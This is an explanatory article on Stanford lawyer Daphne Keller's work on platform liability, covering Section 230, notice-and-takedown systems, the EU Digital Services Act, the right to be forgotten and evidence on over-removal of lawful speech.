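# Daphne Keller on platform liability, content removal and generative AI

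## Keller's career and the laws at issue

Daphne Keller is a lawyer at Stanford University who works on intermediary liability, the rules on when an internet company is legally responsible for what its users say or do. An intermediary, now usually called a "platform", is a service that carries, stores or finds other people's content, such as a host, search engine or social network. Lawsuits over these rules usually set a company against someone hurt by a post, and the person who wrote the post is often not in court. Keller's work is mostly about that person. "Laws that regulate Internet platforms also regulate ordinary internet users," she said in the Charles Koch Foundation's *New Stanford program will explore implications of making companies responsible* (2020), a notice of a grant for her research.

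Keller has made this argument directly to lawmakers and judges, testifying to the US Senate and the European Parliament and filing briefs in two Supreme Court cases on platforms, in 2023 and 2024. The law she defends most often, Section 230, turned thirty in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Revisits Liability Law as Tech Industry Battles in Court* (2026) reported that senators were still weighing whether and how to change it.

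### From Google to Stanford

Keller spent about ten years at Google. Until 2015 she was an associate general counsel with primary responsibility for the company's search products, according to Stanford Law School's page *Daphne Keller*. Her work ranged from lawsuits and legislation to decisions on individual takedown demands. In *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform*, a 2024 article for the legal publication Lawfare, she recalled two complaints from 2004. A fraternity objected that someone had disclosed its secret handshake, and a Turkish politician wanted Google to suppress critical news reports. Google declined the politician's request, and he dropped the matter. Much of her work concerned countries other than the United States, according to Stanford Law School's 2015 *New Director for CIS Intermediary Liability Project*. This included work on the "right to be forgotten", the right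 under EU data protection law to have certain personal information removed, especially from search results for one's name.

In September 2015 Keller became director of intermediary liability at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), and she held the post until 2020. She then led the Program on Platform Regulation at the university's Cyber Policy Center. The law school now lists her as director of platform regulation in its Program in Law, Science and Technology. Several biographies still give her previous job, including the one at CIS, where she remains a non-residential fellow.

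No announcement marks Keller's change of post, but two podcasts place it between June and November 2025. Lawfare's *Censorship, Civilizational Allies, and Codes of Practice* (2025) introduced her by her old title on June 10. By November 6, Harbath (2025) was calling her "Director of Platform Regulation at Stanford" in *How Law Shapes Online Speech*. The change most likely came with a reorganisation in September, when the Tech Impact and Policy Center, which has a broader remit, replaced the Stanford Cyber Policy Center. The witness list for a Senate hearing in March 2026 gives her new title in full.

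Keller's years at Google gave her useful knowledge and also an interest that readers should know about. Few academics in the field have had to decide, with a deadline and a budget, whether a complaint justified removing a page. But Google gains a great deal from rules that limit its liability. Company lawyers also get a partial view, because they see bad complaints every day but never hear from people who suffered real harm and gave up on complaining. Keller is open about her position. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Toward Clearer Conversation About Platform Liability*, a 2018 reply to the legal scholar Olivier Sylvain, she cited her years in-house at Google and described herself as "very wary of tinkering with intermediary liability law". Funding is also relevant. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Announcing the New Program on Platform Regulation* names the Knight, Charles Koch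 and Hewlett foundations as funders, along with Microsoft, which runs its own search engine. This background doesn't refute her arguments, but it is a reason to put more weight on evidence that outsiders can check than on recollection.

### One restaurant review under three rules

Suppose a diner writes on a review site that she saw rats in a restaurant's kitchen. The owner says the review is defamatory, meaning that it is a false statement of fact that damages the restaurant's reputation, and demands that the site delete it. The site has no first-hand knowledge of whether the review is true. The diner is legally responsible for her own words under any rule, but the site's risk in leaving them up depends on the rule.

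Under immunity, the site may ignore the complaint. A 26-word sentence in Section 230, part of a 1996 US statute, provides this immunity. No provider or user of an "interactive computer service" may be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. A defamation claim needs a publisher or speaker, so the owner has a case against the diner but not against the site. This holds even if the owner sent a letter, the owner is right, or the site employs people to remove bad reviews. Congress particularly wanted to protect sites that moderate, because two earlier court rulings had implied that a service that moderated its users' posts took on responsibility for them.

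Dickinson (2022), in *Toward Textual Internet Immunity*, a critique of how courts have read the statute, describes online companies as "absolutely immune" from suits over third-party content. For the rat review that is about right. As a general description it is too strong, because Section 230 leaves out several kinds of claim:

- federal crimes, so that federal prosecutors can still charge a platform;
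- intellectual property, which includes copyright;
- certain claims over trafficking and prostitution, which Congress carved out in 2018.

The immunity also covers only content that "another" party provided. If the site itself writes that the kitchen has rats, it is liable like anyone else. Text that a company's own AI system generates therefore raises a separate problem.

Under the second rule, notice and takedown, a site is safe until somebody tells it about illegal content, and it risks liability if it then keeps the content up. The United States has had this rule for copyright since the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. The act would not help the restaurant owner with the claim about rats. But if the diner had illustrated her review with a photograph copied from the restaurant's website, the owner could send a notice about the picture, and the site would have to remove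 it promptly to keep its protection. The diner could object and ask the site to restore the picture, and the act provides penalties for complaints made in bad faith. The Take It Down Act of 2025 added a takedown duty for intimate images published without consent.

The EU's hosting rule, which dates from the eCommerce Directive of 2000, is much wider and covers every kind of illegal content, including defamation. A European site that receives the owner's complaint therefore has to decide whether the claim about rats is illegal. If it is, and the site knows this but doesn't act quickly, the site loses its protection from liability. The owner must still show that the review broke the law, but the site now risks liability by waiting. In *Who Do You Sue?* (2019), Keller observed that such laws aim only to enforce existing limits on speech but also give platforms a reason to remove posts that are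 merely controversial, a problem known as over-removal.

The third rule, a duty to monitor, requires the site to look for defamatory reviews itself instead of waiting for a letter. In practice, it must examine every review, including the great majority that nobody will ever complain about. Many intermediary liability laws expressly forbid governments to impose this duty. The usual exception is child sexual abuse imagery, for which automatic detection is fairly uncontroversial because such images are illegal in every context. The rat review, by contrast, is unlawful only if there were no rats, which the site can't determine from the text.

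### The Digital Services Act

Since 2022 the EU's hosting rule has been part of a much larger law, the Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA applies to any service offered to users in the EU, wherever the company is based, and fines can reach 6% of global annual revenue, as the Federalist Society's *The Digital Services Act and Global Free Speech* sets out. The law's additions are largely procedural. Platforms must explain their speech rules clearly, give reasons when they remove something, and let users appeal. National authorities designate "trusted flaggers", organisations whose complaints get priority. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their services create, and give researchers access to data.

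In *The EU's new Digital Services Act and the Rest of the World* (2022), Keller expected the act to bring real benefits to users outside Europe, because platforms would build its transparency and appeal systems once and deploy them everywhere. But she has also warned, in Stanford CIS's *The Brussels Effect*, that a government with bad intentions could abuse the act's trusted-flagger system and risk assessments.

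American politicians have called the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) censorship of speech in the United States. Keller (2025), in *A Primer on Cross-Border Speech Regulation and the EU's Digital Services Act*, replied that nothing in it requires platforms to change what American users can see and share. *Does the EU's Digital Services Act Violate Freedom of Speech?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, agrees that the text of the law only requires a platform to restrict content where that content is illegal. But CSIS worries that a company may find it simpler to delete a post worldwide, because blocking it country by country is expensive and easy to get around. CSIS presents this as a prediction. Keller makes the same kind of prediction about other laws, and it can't be tested by reading the DSA.

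### A menu for lawmakers

Real statutes mix the three rules and adjust them. Keller's *Build Your Own Intermediary Liability Law* (2019) sets out the possible adjustments for American lawmakers, who in her view had not thought hard about the subject in decades. She starts from three goals that such laws are meant to balance: preventing harm, protecting speech and public participation, and leaving room for technical innovation and new competitors. Each adjustment gives up some of one goal for more of another.

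The legal choice that affects the diner most is who decides whether her review is illegal. A law can leave that decision to the site, or it can keep the site immune from liability until a court has ruled. Many free-expression groups favour the second model, usually with an exception for material as recognisable and dangerous as child abuse images. Its drawback is that an owner whose complaint is true has to wait for a judge. A legislature that finds the wait too long could create a faster court or administrative procedure without making the site decide.

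If the decision does stay with the site, procedure matters. The law can require the owner to say precisely what is false, require the site to notify the diner and hear her side, and penalise owners who lie. Keller also points out that a person harmed by a post can often sue the platform to have it removed, while the person who wrote it can almost never sue to have it restored. When she wrote, some European laws had begun to give speakers that right, but she thought it unclear how well they would work.

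Instead of deleting the review, a site can attach a warning to it or stop recommending it, and a search engine can drop it from the results for one query and keep it for others. Lawmakers can also set different duties for different services. A site can take down one comment, but the company that registers its domain name can only switch off the whole site, so it makes sense to put more of the duty on the site. Duties could also depend on a service's size, though it is hard to write such a rule without catching a large non-commercial site like Wikipedia. And the law can vary by type of claim, with urgent removal for child abuse images, a notice system for copyright, and a court ruling for defamation, where the facts are in dispute.

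Some of the choices concern how the law treats mistakes. A legislature can prescribe exact steps or demand "reasonable" conduct. Platforms that cannot afford a lawyer for every complaint tend to prefer exact steps, as do many advocates of free expression. The law can punish a platform for each post it wrongly leaves up, or only for running a bad system overall. Keller thinks the second approach generally weakens the motive to over-remove, but suits countries where people trust the regulators. The law can also shift the risk back to the author, for example by making the restaurant owner pursue the diner before suing the site. That only works if someone can identify the diner, which puts anonymous speech at risk.

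Keller compares all this to cooking because the ingredients change one another. A rule that makes the site liable for defamation it "knows" about has a different effect if the diner has had a chance to reply than if the site has heard only from the owner. The guide is good at showing that lawmakers have more than two options. It does not measure how much any of them would change, and when Keller says that a choice reduces over-removal, she is mostly reasoning from incentives.

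### What the First Amendment rules out

The US Constitution forbids many of the items on that menu, but Keller did not mark which ones. The First Amendment restrains the government but not private companies, so the review site may delete a review for swearing, for rudeness, or for mentioning rats at all, though Congress could pass no general law against any of these. Most of what people want platforms to remove is also legal speech. Hate speech and disinformation, for example, are largely legal in the United States, and lawyers call such material "lawful but awful".

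So repealing Section 230 would do less than many of its opponents hope. In her Senate testimony, the *Statement of Daphne Keller* (2026), Keller called it "simply false" that repeal would make platforms liable for speech that the Constitution protects. If the diner had written only that this was the worst meal of her life, that would be an opinion, and the owner would lose with or without Section 230. But repeal would take away the site's quick way to get the suit dismissed, so it might have to defend the opinion at length. For a factual claim, such as the one about rats, the site might have to find out whether it was true or pay the owner.

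The Constitution also limits the liability that the law may impose on intermediaries, even for illegal speech. Keller cites *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. A bookseller liable for every book will sell only the ones he has inspected, so the public loses lawful books along with the obscene ones. A strict duty to monitor reviews for defamation would be open to the same objection.

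Governments can get around these limits by pressuring companies that are free to delete what they like. *Who Do You Sue?* distinguishes direct regulation from informal pressure, or "jawboning", and from the influence of one country's demands on speech in another. Legislators have also tried subtler methods, such as using legal immunities as leverage against lawful speech. Keller (2025), in *Regulated Democracy and Regulated Speech*, argued that these have much the same constitutional defect as an outright ban. A law forcing the site to carry every lawful review might violate the site's speech and property rights. It would also expose ordinary users to abuse and pornography that they would rather the site had removed.

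### How platforms behave

Throughout her work, Keller examines how platforms respond to legal demands, a question that constitutional limits on legislatures do little to answer. She told the Senate that every law on platform speech is a prediction, "and a gamble", about how companies and users will react. For example, a review site that receives a restaurant owner's letter demanding the removal of a review earns almost nothing from that review. If the site fights the demand, it pays a lawyer, and if it deletes the review, the diner who wrote it may never notice. A rule that looks balanced on paper can therefore favor removal in practice, because only fighting the demand costs the platform money.

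She tests such predictions by looking at where Section 230 does not apply, which includes some American claims and the laws of other countries. Platforms there already operate under the rules that reformers propose. The comparison is useful but rough, because a copyright complaint often depends on whether one file matches another, while the complaint about the rats depends on what was in a kitchen. A site that handles copyright complaints badly might do better or worse with one like that. Still, copyright and the right to be forgotten have produced millions of takedown demands, and researchers have examined some of them.

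## How takedown demands remove lawful speech

The best evidence of how notice and takedown works in practice comes from American copyright law, because companies have given millions of the complaints they receive to Lumen, a public archive at Harvard. That law also protects speakers more than most takedown laws do, so if lawful posts are removed under it, they are probably removed under less protective laws too.

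### From complaint to restoration

To complain about the copied photograph, the restaurant owner must send a notice that identifies the picture, says where it appears and gives his contact details. He must also state that he believes in good faith that she had no permission, and declare under penalty of perjury that he is entitled to complain.

The site may or may not review the notice. It may refuse to act, at the risk of a lawsuit. If it removes the picture, it tells the diner, who can send a counter-notice saying the removal was a mistake. The site forwards the counter-notice to the owner, who has ten days to sue her. If he sues, the picture stays down while the case runs. If he doesn't, the site can put it back between ten and fourteen days after her counter-notice.

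Services usually remove the picture before the diner has said anything. For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen online services and senders of notices, and found that some of the largest services acted on most notices within minutes. One company called the wait for restoration "an eternity on the Internet". That wait can matter a good deal for political speech. In October 2008, YouTube removed several of John McCain's presidential campaign advertisements in response to takedown notices. Search engines do not have to notify the author of the material they remove.

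Hardly anyone appeals a takedown by filing a counter-notice. Only one of the companies and copyright holders in the interviews received more than a handful of counter-notices a year, and many received none. An author who files one gives the accuser their name and address and risks a lawsuit in which damages can reach $150,000 for each work. Copyright holders complained that foreign pirates file bogus counter-notices because they know nobody will sue them in their home countries. One sender of nearly 9,000 notices to Google had received seven counter-notices in two years. Five came from Russian or Ukrainian file-sharing sites, and the other two followed the sender's own errors.

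### Why removal is the cheap choice

Suppose, using invented figures, that a post earns the site 5 cents. If the site keeps the post after a complaint, it pays $50 for a legal review and runs a 2% chance of losing a $10,000 judgment, an average cost of $200. Keeping the post therefore costs $250 on average, compared with 5 cents for deleting it. Even if the complaint is baseless and the site would certainly win, it has to pay for the review to find that out, and the review alone costs a thousand times what the post earns.

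A penalty for deleting lawful posts would change these sums only if authors objected. If the site owed $300 for each wrongful removal but only one author in a hundred appealed, it would pay an average of $3 per wrongful removal. To address this problem, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec tested in an experiment a system where an author pays a deposit to take the dispute to an independent body, and the platform must reimburse the deposit if the author wins. More authors took part and more cases had the correct outcome, according to a running list of studies that Keller keeps at the Stanford Center for Internet and Society.

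Some companies behave much as the calculation suggests. Four of the services Urban and colleagues interviewed removed everything they received a notice about, and another described rejecting a doubtful notice as "betting the company". But services with loyal communities were more willing to push back, because unfair deletions drive users away, and many company lawyers said they felt obliged to resist abuse. Keller (2017), in *The Right Tools*, cites company reports from 2015 in which Tumblr rejected about 15% of copyright requests, Twitter 29%, and the company behind WordPress 45%, whereas a company that counted only its legal costs would have rejected almost none.

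### What the studies counted

Debates about over-removal often confuse three events. An invalid complaint is a demand without a good legal basis, whatever the platform does about it. A wrongful removal happens when a platform deletes lawful material in response to a legal demand. A platform can also delete a lawful post for breaking the platform's own rules, possibly without any legal demand. In her argument about liability, Keller mainly predicts wrongful removals, but most of the large datasets count complaints.

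Platforms receive many bad complaints. In *Internet Platforms*, Keller describes a man who tried to hide web pages that listed him on sex-offender registries, and people who forged court orders to get search results removed. The volume of complaints makes the bad ones harder to catch. Google's web search received a few hundred copyright notices in 2006 and about two million a day in 2016.

Urban and colleagues estimated how common bad requests are by having law students check, by hand, a random sample of 1,826 of the 108 million requests that reached Lumen between May and October 2013. In 4.2% of the sampled requests, the targeted page plainly did not match the work the sender claimed to own. For instance, the British record industry's trade body asked Google to remove a link to the film *The House of Usher* while trying to protect the singer Usher. In all, 28.4% of requests were of questionable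 validity, for example because the use might have been a lawful quotation or the notice might not have identified the work properly.

That figure measures how many requests were questionable, not how many led to wrongful removals. Some of those requests would have proved valid on a closer look, and the researchers did not measure how often Google complied. Nearly all the requests concerned Google's web search, and more than two-thirds targeted the kind of sites people use to share pirated files, so few of the mistakes affected anyone like the diner. But the figure may be too low, because Google kept some of the notices it had rejected out of the archive, and the researchers generally assumed that a request was valid if the page was already gone. Google helped fund the work, but neither it nor the other funder saw the results before publication.

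Ordinary speakers were more exposed in a second sample, of requests to Google's image search, where many of the notices targeted blogs, personal websites and social media. Serious questions about validity arose for 70% of the requests, but one person had sent more than half of them, and all of that person's requests were probably invalid. Without those requests, the share falls to 36.8%, according to the project's summary of *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016).

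A study of Israeli websites is more favourable to copyright holders. Sharon Bar-Ziv and Niva Elkin-Koren examined 9,890 requests to Google about pages on Israeli domains, from the same six months. About two-thirds had nothing to do with copyright, and most of those came from one sender and concerned damage to somebody's reputation. Among the genuine copyright requests, at least 88% identified clear infringements and only 5% targeted material that was probably lawful, according to Keller's list. The danger to lawful speech therefore came mostly from defamation complaints submitted as copyright requests. *Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren (2018)*, a summary in the Copyright Evidence research wiki, adds that nobody filed a counter-notice and that 85% of the infringing material remained on the original sites after Google had removed the links.

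Researchers can observe wrongful removal by posting something lawful and then complaining about it. In 2004 the Dutch campaign group Bits of Freedom put a famous nineteenth-century essay, long out of copyright, on accounts with ten internet providers and sent each a false copyright notice. Seven took it down. An Oxford team did the same with a passage from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. A British provider removed it without question, but an American one first asked for the sworn statements that US law requires, which suggests that even modest formalities can stop a false claim. Rishabh Dara sent increasingly unreasonable demands to Indian companies, some of which removed material that the demands had not mentioned. These experiments, all in Keller's list, are the cleanest evidence for the incentive she describes, but they are small and old, and most of the companies were very different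 from a modern social network.

The opposite error, leaving up material that the law requires platforms to remove, has received much less attention. Copyright Evidence's *Perel and Elkin-Koren (2017)* reports that when researchers complained to Israeli sites about material that did infringe copyright, half of the video-sharing sites removed it but only 12.5% of the image-sharing sites did. Keller acknowledges this gap in her list of studies. She writes that many of them come from academics or advocates with a particular interest in free expression, and that she would like to see more data from copyright holders and people suing for defamation.

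Evidence on whether appeals could correct mistakes is mixed. Jon Penney asked 1,296 people how they would react to a copyright takedown, and only 34% said they would challenge one they thought was wrong. But a French government survey from 2020 found that 58% of users whose uploads had been blocked challenged the most recent block, and 56% of those challenges succeeded. Disputing a block inside an app is probably less frightening than sending a legal document to one's accuser. People who challenge a block tend to have better cases than those who let it go, so the success rate doesn't mean that half of all blocks were wrong.

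The Future of Free Speech, a research group, examined deleted comments from 60 of the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden. *Most Comments Deleted From Social Media Platforms in Germany, France, and Sweden* (Mchangama, 2024) reports that between 87.5% and 99.7% of the deleted comments were legal, depending on the country and platform. Mchangama, who directs the group, suggests that German platforms were too cautious because NetzDG, a 2017 German law, threatened them with heavy fines for leaving illegal posts up. The lowest figures came from France and Sweden, where NetzDG did not apply, but the great majority of deleted comments there were legal too. The researchers also could not tell whether the platform, the page's administrator or the user had deleted a comment, and platforms and administrators often remove legal insults because they don't want them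 on the page. The study therefore does not establish how much of this lawful speech was removed because of liability.

### The right to be forgotten

In 1998 the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed a 36-word notice about the debts of Mario Costeja, a lawyer whose home had been repossessed. The notice ran once, but Cunningham recounts in *Privacy Law That Does Not Protect Privacy* that Google searches kept returning it. Costeja complained, and in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Google Spain* that people can ask a search engine to drop certain results from searches for their names. The newspaper's page stayed online, and Google could still show it for other searches.

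For each request, the search engine must weigh the person's privacy against the public's interest in finding the page, which is greater if the person plays a role in public life. So a bankrupt private citizen may succeed where a politician with the same debts would fail. The court left the first decision to Google, and anyone Google turns down can go to a data protection regulator or a court.

Defamation law could not help Costeja, because the notice about him was true, and nobody had done anything wrong by printing it. The court based the right on privacy instead, reasoning that a search for a name gathers scattered facts into a profile of a person, which can intrude more than any one page does. European regulators added that readers lose little, because the page itself survives. Discretion matters too, because a person trying to put an old matter to rest may not want the publisher to hear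 about it. The international federation of library associations replied that hiding a page from search has much the same effect as deleting it. That overstates the effect on a researcher looking up property auctions of the 1990s, who will still find the notice. It is about right for someone searching for Costeja by name, which is the search the court meant to affect.

In *The Right Tools*, Keller takes no position on whether the right is a good idea. Her objection is to procedure. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, contains rules for erasing personal data that make sense for a company's customer files, and she argues that they work badly for something another person has written. Suppose that the review names the restaurant's chef, and the chef demands its removal under the GDPR instead of complaining of defamation. On Keller's reading, the diner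 is worse off at nearly every step:

- **Before review.** The chef can ask the site to "restrict" the review, which means hiding it while the site considers the request. If the chef disputes the claim about rats, the site may have to keep the review hidden until it has checked the kitchen, which it can't do. Under the ordinary EU hosting rule, the site can leave a post up while it assesses the complaint.
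- **Notice to the author.** Regulators told Google not to notify publishers routinely when it dropped their pages from search results. The same reasoning could stop a site from telling the diner, who is the person most likely to spot a mistake.
- **Privacy.** The GDPR seems to entitle the chef to any information the site has about the source of the data, which here means the diner.
- **Appeal.** If the site refuses, the chef can take it to a data protection authority at no great cost. The diner is usually absent from that procedure, and no public agency exists to argue for her.

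The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Keller expects specialist lawyers would tell a company acting in good faith not to worry about fines this large, but a start-up in India or Brazil may not have such lawyers.

She proposed applying the EU's ordinary takedown rules to these requests and sparing companies from fines when they refuse one in good faith. Keller (2015), in *Solving Data Protection Problems with E-Commerce Directive Tools*, conceded that the ordinary rules also lead to widespread over-removal, but called them "worlds better" than the draft GDPR.

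Keller was interpreting the GDPR before any court had applied it, and she said that much of it was ambiguous. It was unclear whether social networks and other hosts had to honour such requests. The GDPR also lets a company keep material public to protect other people's rights, an exception that could defeat almost every demand to hide a post. In 2022 the Court of Justice treated publishers less harshly on disputed facts than Keller had feared. It ruled that a person who wants a search result removed as inaccurate must show that the information is manifestly inaccurate, and that the search engine does not have to investigate the facts itself.

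In Senate testimony in March 2026, Keller cited Google's report that nearly half of the right-to-be-forgotten claims it has received, against 7.8 million web pages, were legally invalid. Google's own count is weak evidence of wrongful removals, because Google can refuse the requests it recognises as invalid. If anything, the figure shows Google refusing demands on a huge scale. European regulators who reviewed a number of refusals in 2015 agreed with the search engines in the great majority of cases. Any wrongful removals would be among the requests that Google granted, and outsiders can hardly check those, because a public list of the pages would undo the removals.

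### What the Digital Services Act added

The Digital Services Act gives authors several of the protections that Keller had found missing. Anyone sending a notice must now explain why the material is illegal and say exactly where it is. A notice removes a host's protection from liability only if a careful host could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination", which should help the diner in a dispute over facts.

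If the site removes her review anyway, she has at least six months to appeal to the site for free, and the site may not leave the decision to software alone. If she loses, she can go to an independent dispute body. The site pays that body's fees if she wins, but it doesn't have to follow the body's decision. Platforms must also suspend people who keep sending plainly unfounded notices. Mchangama, a critic of European speech regulation, credits the act for its appeals.

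These rights have gaps. Small companies, which are the least able to pay for legal review, are largely exempt from the appeal rules. The act also leaves data protection law in force and does not explicitly say that a search engine is a host, so a publisher whose page disappears from search results for a person's name may not benefit. Appeals still come after deletion, so they protect only authors who are willing to object.

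### No one to take to court

In *Who Do You Sue?*, Keller argues that authors who lose an appeal and then sue often fail, even if a government was behind the removal, because the platform and the state can each say the other is responsible. For example, in 2016 Spain's data protection regulator fined Google €150,000 for telling a publisher that it had removed a page from its search results. The regulator reasoned that publishers have no legal right to appear in Google's results, so the publisher had no interest in being told. It thus treated Google's freedom to rank pages as it likes as a reason to disregard the publisher, although Google had removed the page because the law required it.

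American authors face a similar problem. Those who sue the platform lose, because the First Amendment does not bind private companies. Suing the government is no easier. When Craigslist stopped carrying certain advertisements because of a new liability law, a user whose lawful advertisements had disappeared challenged the law, but a court held that he had no standing.

Informal pressure is even harder to challenge. The European Commission persuaded Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube to ban hate speech in their own rules. On paper, a user who loses a post under those rules has broken a contract with a company, and can't easily invoke the free-speech guarantees that bind governments. Courts sometimes intervene. A federal appeals court ruled that an Illinois sheriff had acted unconstitutionally when he pressed credit-card companies to stop serving Backpage, a classified advertising site.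 But Backpage had evidence of an official's open threats, and it lost its payment services before it won.

Ordinary users rarely have such evidence. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that several users could not sue federal officials over the removal of their posts because they had not shown that official pressure, rather than the platforms' own judgment, caused the removals.

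## Section 230, recommendation and design rules

For the claims that Section 230 covers, the law removes platforms' legal incentive to take down too much content. Keller counted this among the law's benefits when she testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on March 18, 2026. She also argued that the law encourages platforms to moderate and keeps lawsuits from bankrupting small ones. Her critics accept that the law has benefits but think they don't justify the harm to victims of online abuse.

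### The moderator's dilemma

Two defamation rulings led Congress to protect sites that moderate. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge rejected a claim against the online service CompuServe over a newsletter that an outside firm wrote and CompuServe did not review. The judge compared CompuServe to a bookseller and found that it had no reason to know what the newsletter contained. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), an anonymous user of the Prodigy service had accused a brokerage of fraud (its founders later pleaded guilty to fraud). A New York judge ruled that Prodigy was as responsible for the post as a newspaper is for a letter it prints, because it had content guidelines and used software and staff to enforce them.

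Under these rulings, a review site faced what is called the moderator's dilemma: it would have been safer deleting nothing, because deleting abusive reviews would have made it legally responsible for the review about rats. Keller predicts that without Section 230 most platforms would either remove everything but the blandest material or stop moderating and leave users with scams, pornography and calls for violence.

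Other outcomes are possible. European platforms have never had an immunity as broad as Section 230, yet they moderate and still carry plenty of controversial speech. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform does not lose its protection merely because it voluntarily looks for illegal content. So a legislature can remove most of the dilemma with a narrower law, though platforms would still have a reason to delete lawful posts after a complaint.

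### The cost of winning in court

Keller's best evidence comes from copyright, which Section 230 does not cover. The video site Vimeo employed moderators to remove obscenity, hate speech and other banned material. Copyright holders spent well over a decade arguing in court that those moderators might have seen infringing videos and left them up, though Vimeo has won so far. Veoh, a smaller site that offered much the same service as YouTube, faced very similar copyright claims. Both won on nearly identical grounds. YouTube survived more than $100 million in legal fees, but Veoh went bankrupt in the process.

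These cases show that a legal protection can fail a small company if it has to prove in court that it qualifies. Defamation suits would probably be less dangerous, because copyright law offers large fixed damages for each work and copyright plaintiffs are often wealthy media companies. But a less wealthy plaintiff could still put a start-up in trouble. Keller cites average total spending of $55,000 a month by early-stage start-ups, and one contested lawsuit could easily cost more than that.

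She also told the senators that courts relied mainly on Section 230 in only 42% of the cases where platforms raised it, and that in 28% they found the claims invalid without needing to consider it. She does not name the study in her footnote, but the 42% matches a review of more than 500 court decisions published by the Internet Association (2020), a trade group for internet companies. In *Comments on the Internet Association's Empirical Study of Section 230 Cases*, Goldman (2020) welcomed the review, which was by Elizabeth Banker, but noted limitations in its method. Banker was the group's deputy general counsel (*Testimony of Elizabeth Banker*, 2020).

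The 28% supports Keller's point that many plaintiffs would lose even without Section 230. The 42% is harder to interpret because a court that dismisses a case under Section 230 usually doesn't decide whether the plaintiff had a good claim, so some of those plaintiffs may have suffered legal wrongs. A count of court decisions also leaves out people who decided not to sue after a lawyer told them about Section 230.

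Keller also argued that immunity helps platforms resist governments. When CBS declined to air Stephen Colbert's interview with Senate candidate James Talarico, it stayed up on YouTube. But American broadcasters, unlike websites, need government licences, which may explain the difference better than Section 230 does.

### Victims without a remedy

In *Barnes v. Yahoo!*, a woman's former boyfriend posted fake dating profiles of her with nude photographs and her work phone number, and strange men began arriving at her workplace. The court held that Section 230 barred her negligence claim against Yahoo for leaving the profiles up, but let her argue that the company had broken a promise to remove them. She could sue the former boyfriend, but many victims can't identify the person who posted the material, and a judgment against that person doesn't remove the copies.

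In *Written Testimony of Dr. Mary Anne Franks*, Franks (2024) described Section 230 as a "Good Samaritan" law, meant to encourage voluntary efforts to help others. But courts apply its main immunity even to sites that make no such effort. The Wisconsin Supreme Court applied the immunity to Armslist, a firearms marketplace where a man under a restraining order had found the gun he used to kill his wife and two other women.

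The law professor Danielle Citron argues that harassment also silences people. Women and minorities who face threats often leave online discussions, and a count of wrongly deleted posts leaves out what they would have written. In *Section 230’s Challenge to Civil Rights and Civil Liberties*, Citron (2018) proposed limiting the immunity to platforms that take "reasonable steps" against unlawful uses of their services. What counts as reasonable would depend on the kind of service and the available technology. She compared the warnings of ruin to those employers made when courts first held them responsible for sexual harassment at work. Workplaces survived, and more people could participate on equal terms.

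Citron's proposal could expose small sites to the problem that Veoh faced. A court can often apply Section 230 at the start of a case, but it needs evidence to decide whether a company's moderation was reasonable, and gathering evidence is expensive. A small site that had moderated reasonably might still run out of money before proving it.

In *Discriminatory Designs on User Data* (2018), Sylvain argued that platforms often help cause the harm. Airbnb asked guests for real names and encouraged them to add photographs, and researchers found that hosts were 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African-American names. Facebook's software sorted users into "ethnic affinity" groups, which landlords could use to keep apartment advertisements from minorities. Sylvain thought it implausible to call such companies mere conduits for what users say. He wanted courts to examine how a platform's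 design contributes to illegal conduct, and suggested that Congress add an exception to Section 230 for civil rights violations.

His model was a 2008 ruling on Roommates.com, a site for finding a flatmate. The site made users choose preferences about sex, sexual orientation and family status from a menu, and an appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect the menu. The court found the site immune for a blank text box in which some users had typed racial preferences, because the site had not asked for those.

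Keller replied in *Toward a Clearer Conversation About Platform Liability*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that many of Sylvain's examples had little to do with Section 230. Some were legal, including advertisements aimed at users whom Facebook had labelled as interested in "Jew hater". Others concerned a platform's own conduct, which the immunity doesn't cover. For instance, she thought Section 230 probably wouldn't protect Airbnb if its request for photographs broke fair housing law. A platform that loses immunity can still win its case, as Roommates.com eventually did because fair housing law does not govern the choice of a flatmate.

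The courts have moved towards both Sylvain's and Keller's positions on the design of Facebook's advertising tools. In *Vargas v. Facebook* (2023), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect the tools that let advertisers choose who saw housing advertisements. Sylvain was right that design can make a platform responsible, and Keller was right that this didn't require a new statute. But the plaintiffs needed years of litigation to establish this.

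Her reply is weaker on cases like *Barnes*. She agreed that intimate images posted without consent were a real Section 230 problem. She described how other countries make liability depend on what a platform knows, but she did not endorse any change for the victims. Congress has since addressed those images in the Take It Down Act, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces, but the act gives victims no right to sue the platform. Someone defamed by an anonymous user still has no claim against a site that refuses to help.

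### Liability for ranking

Many reformers would keep platforms' immunity for hosting a post but remove it for amplification, meaning ranking or recommending content. The review site could carry the claim about rats, but would risk liability if it put it at the top of the page. In *Amplification and Its Discontents* (2021), Keller calls herself "largely a skeptic" of such laws.

If the law covers only illegal speech, the site has to decide whether the claim about rats in the kitchen is defamatory, just as it would under notice and takedown. Its ranking software can't help, because it predicts which reviews people will click on, not whether they are true. Because the software ranks every review, liability for amplifying anything illegal is in practice liability for everything on the site. Keller expects platforms would drop ranking or exclude whole subjects. She adds that if platforms could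 reliably identify illegal posts, the law should make them delete those posts rather than just show them to fewer people.

In *United States v. Playboy* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a law burdening speech because of its content must pass the same strict First Amendment test as a law banning it. That makes practical sense for social media, where demoting a post can greatly reduce its audience. When Facebook demoted posts that fact-checkers had rated false, views fell by an average of 80%, and the people who posted them may never notice the demotion.

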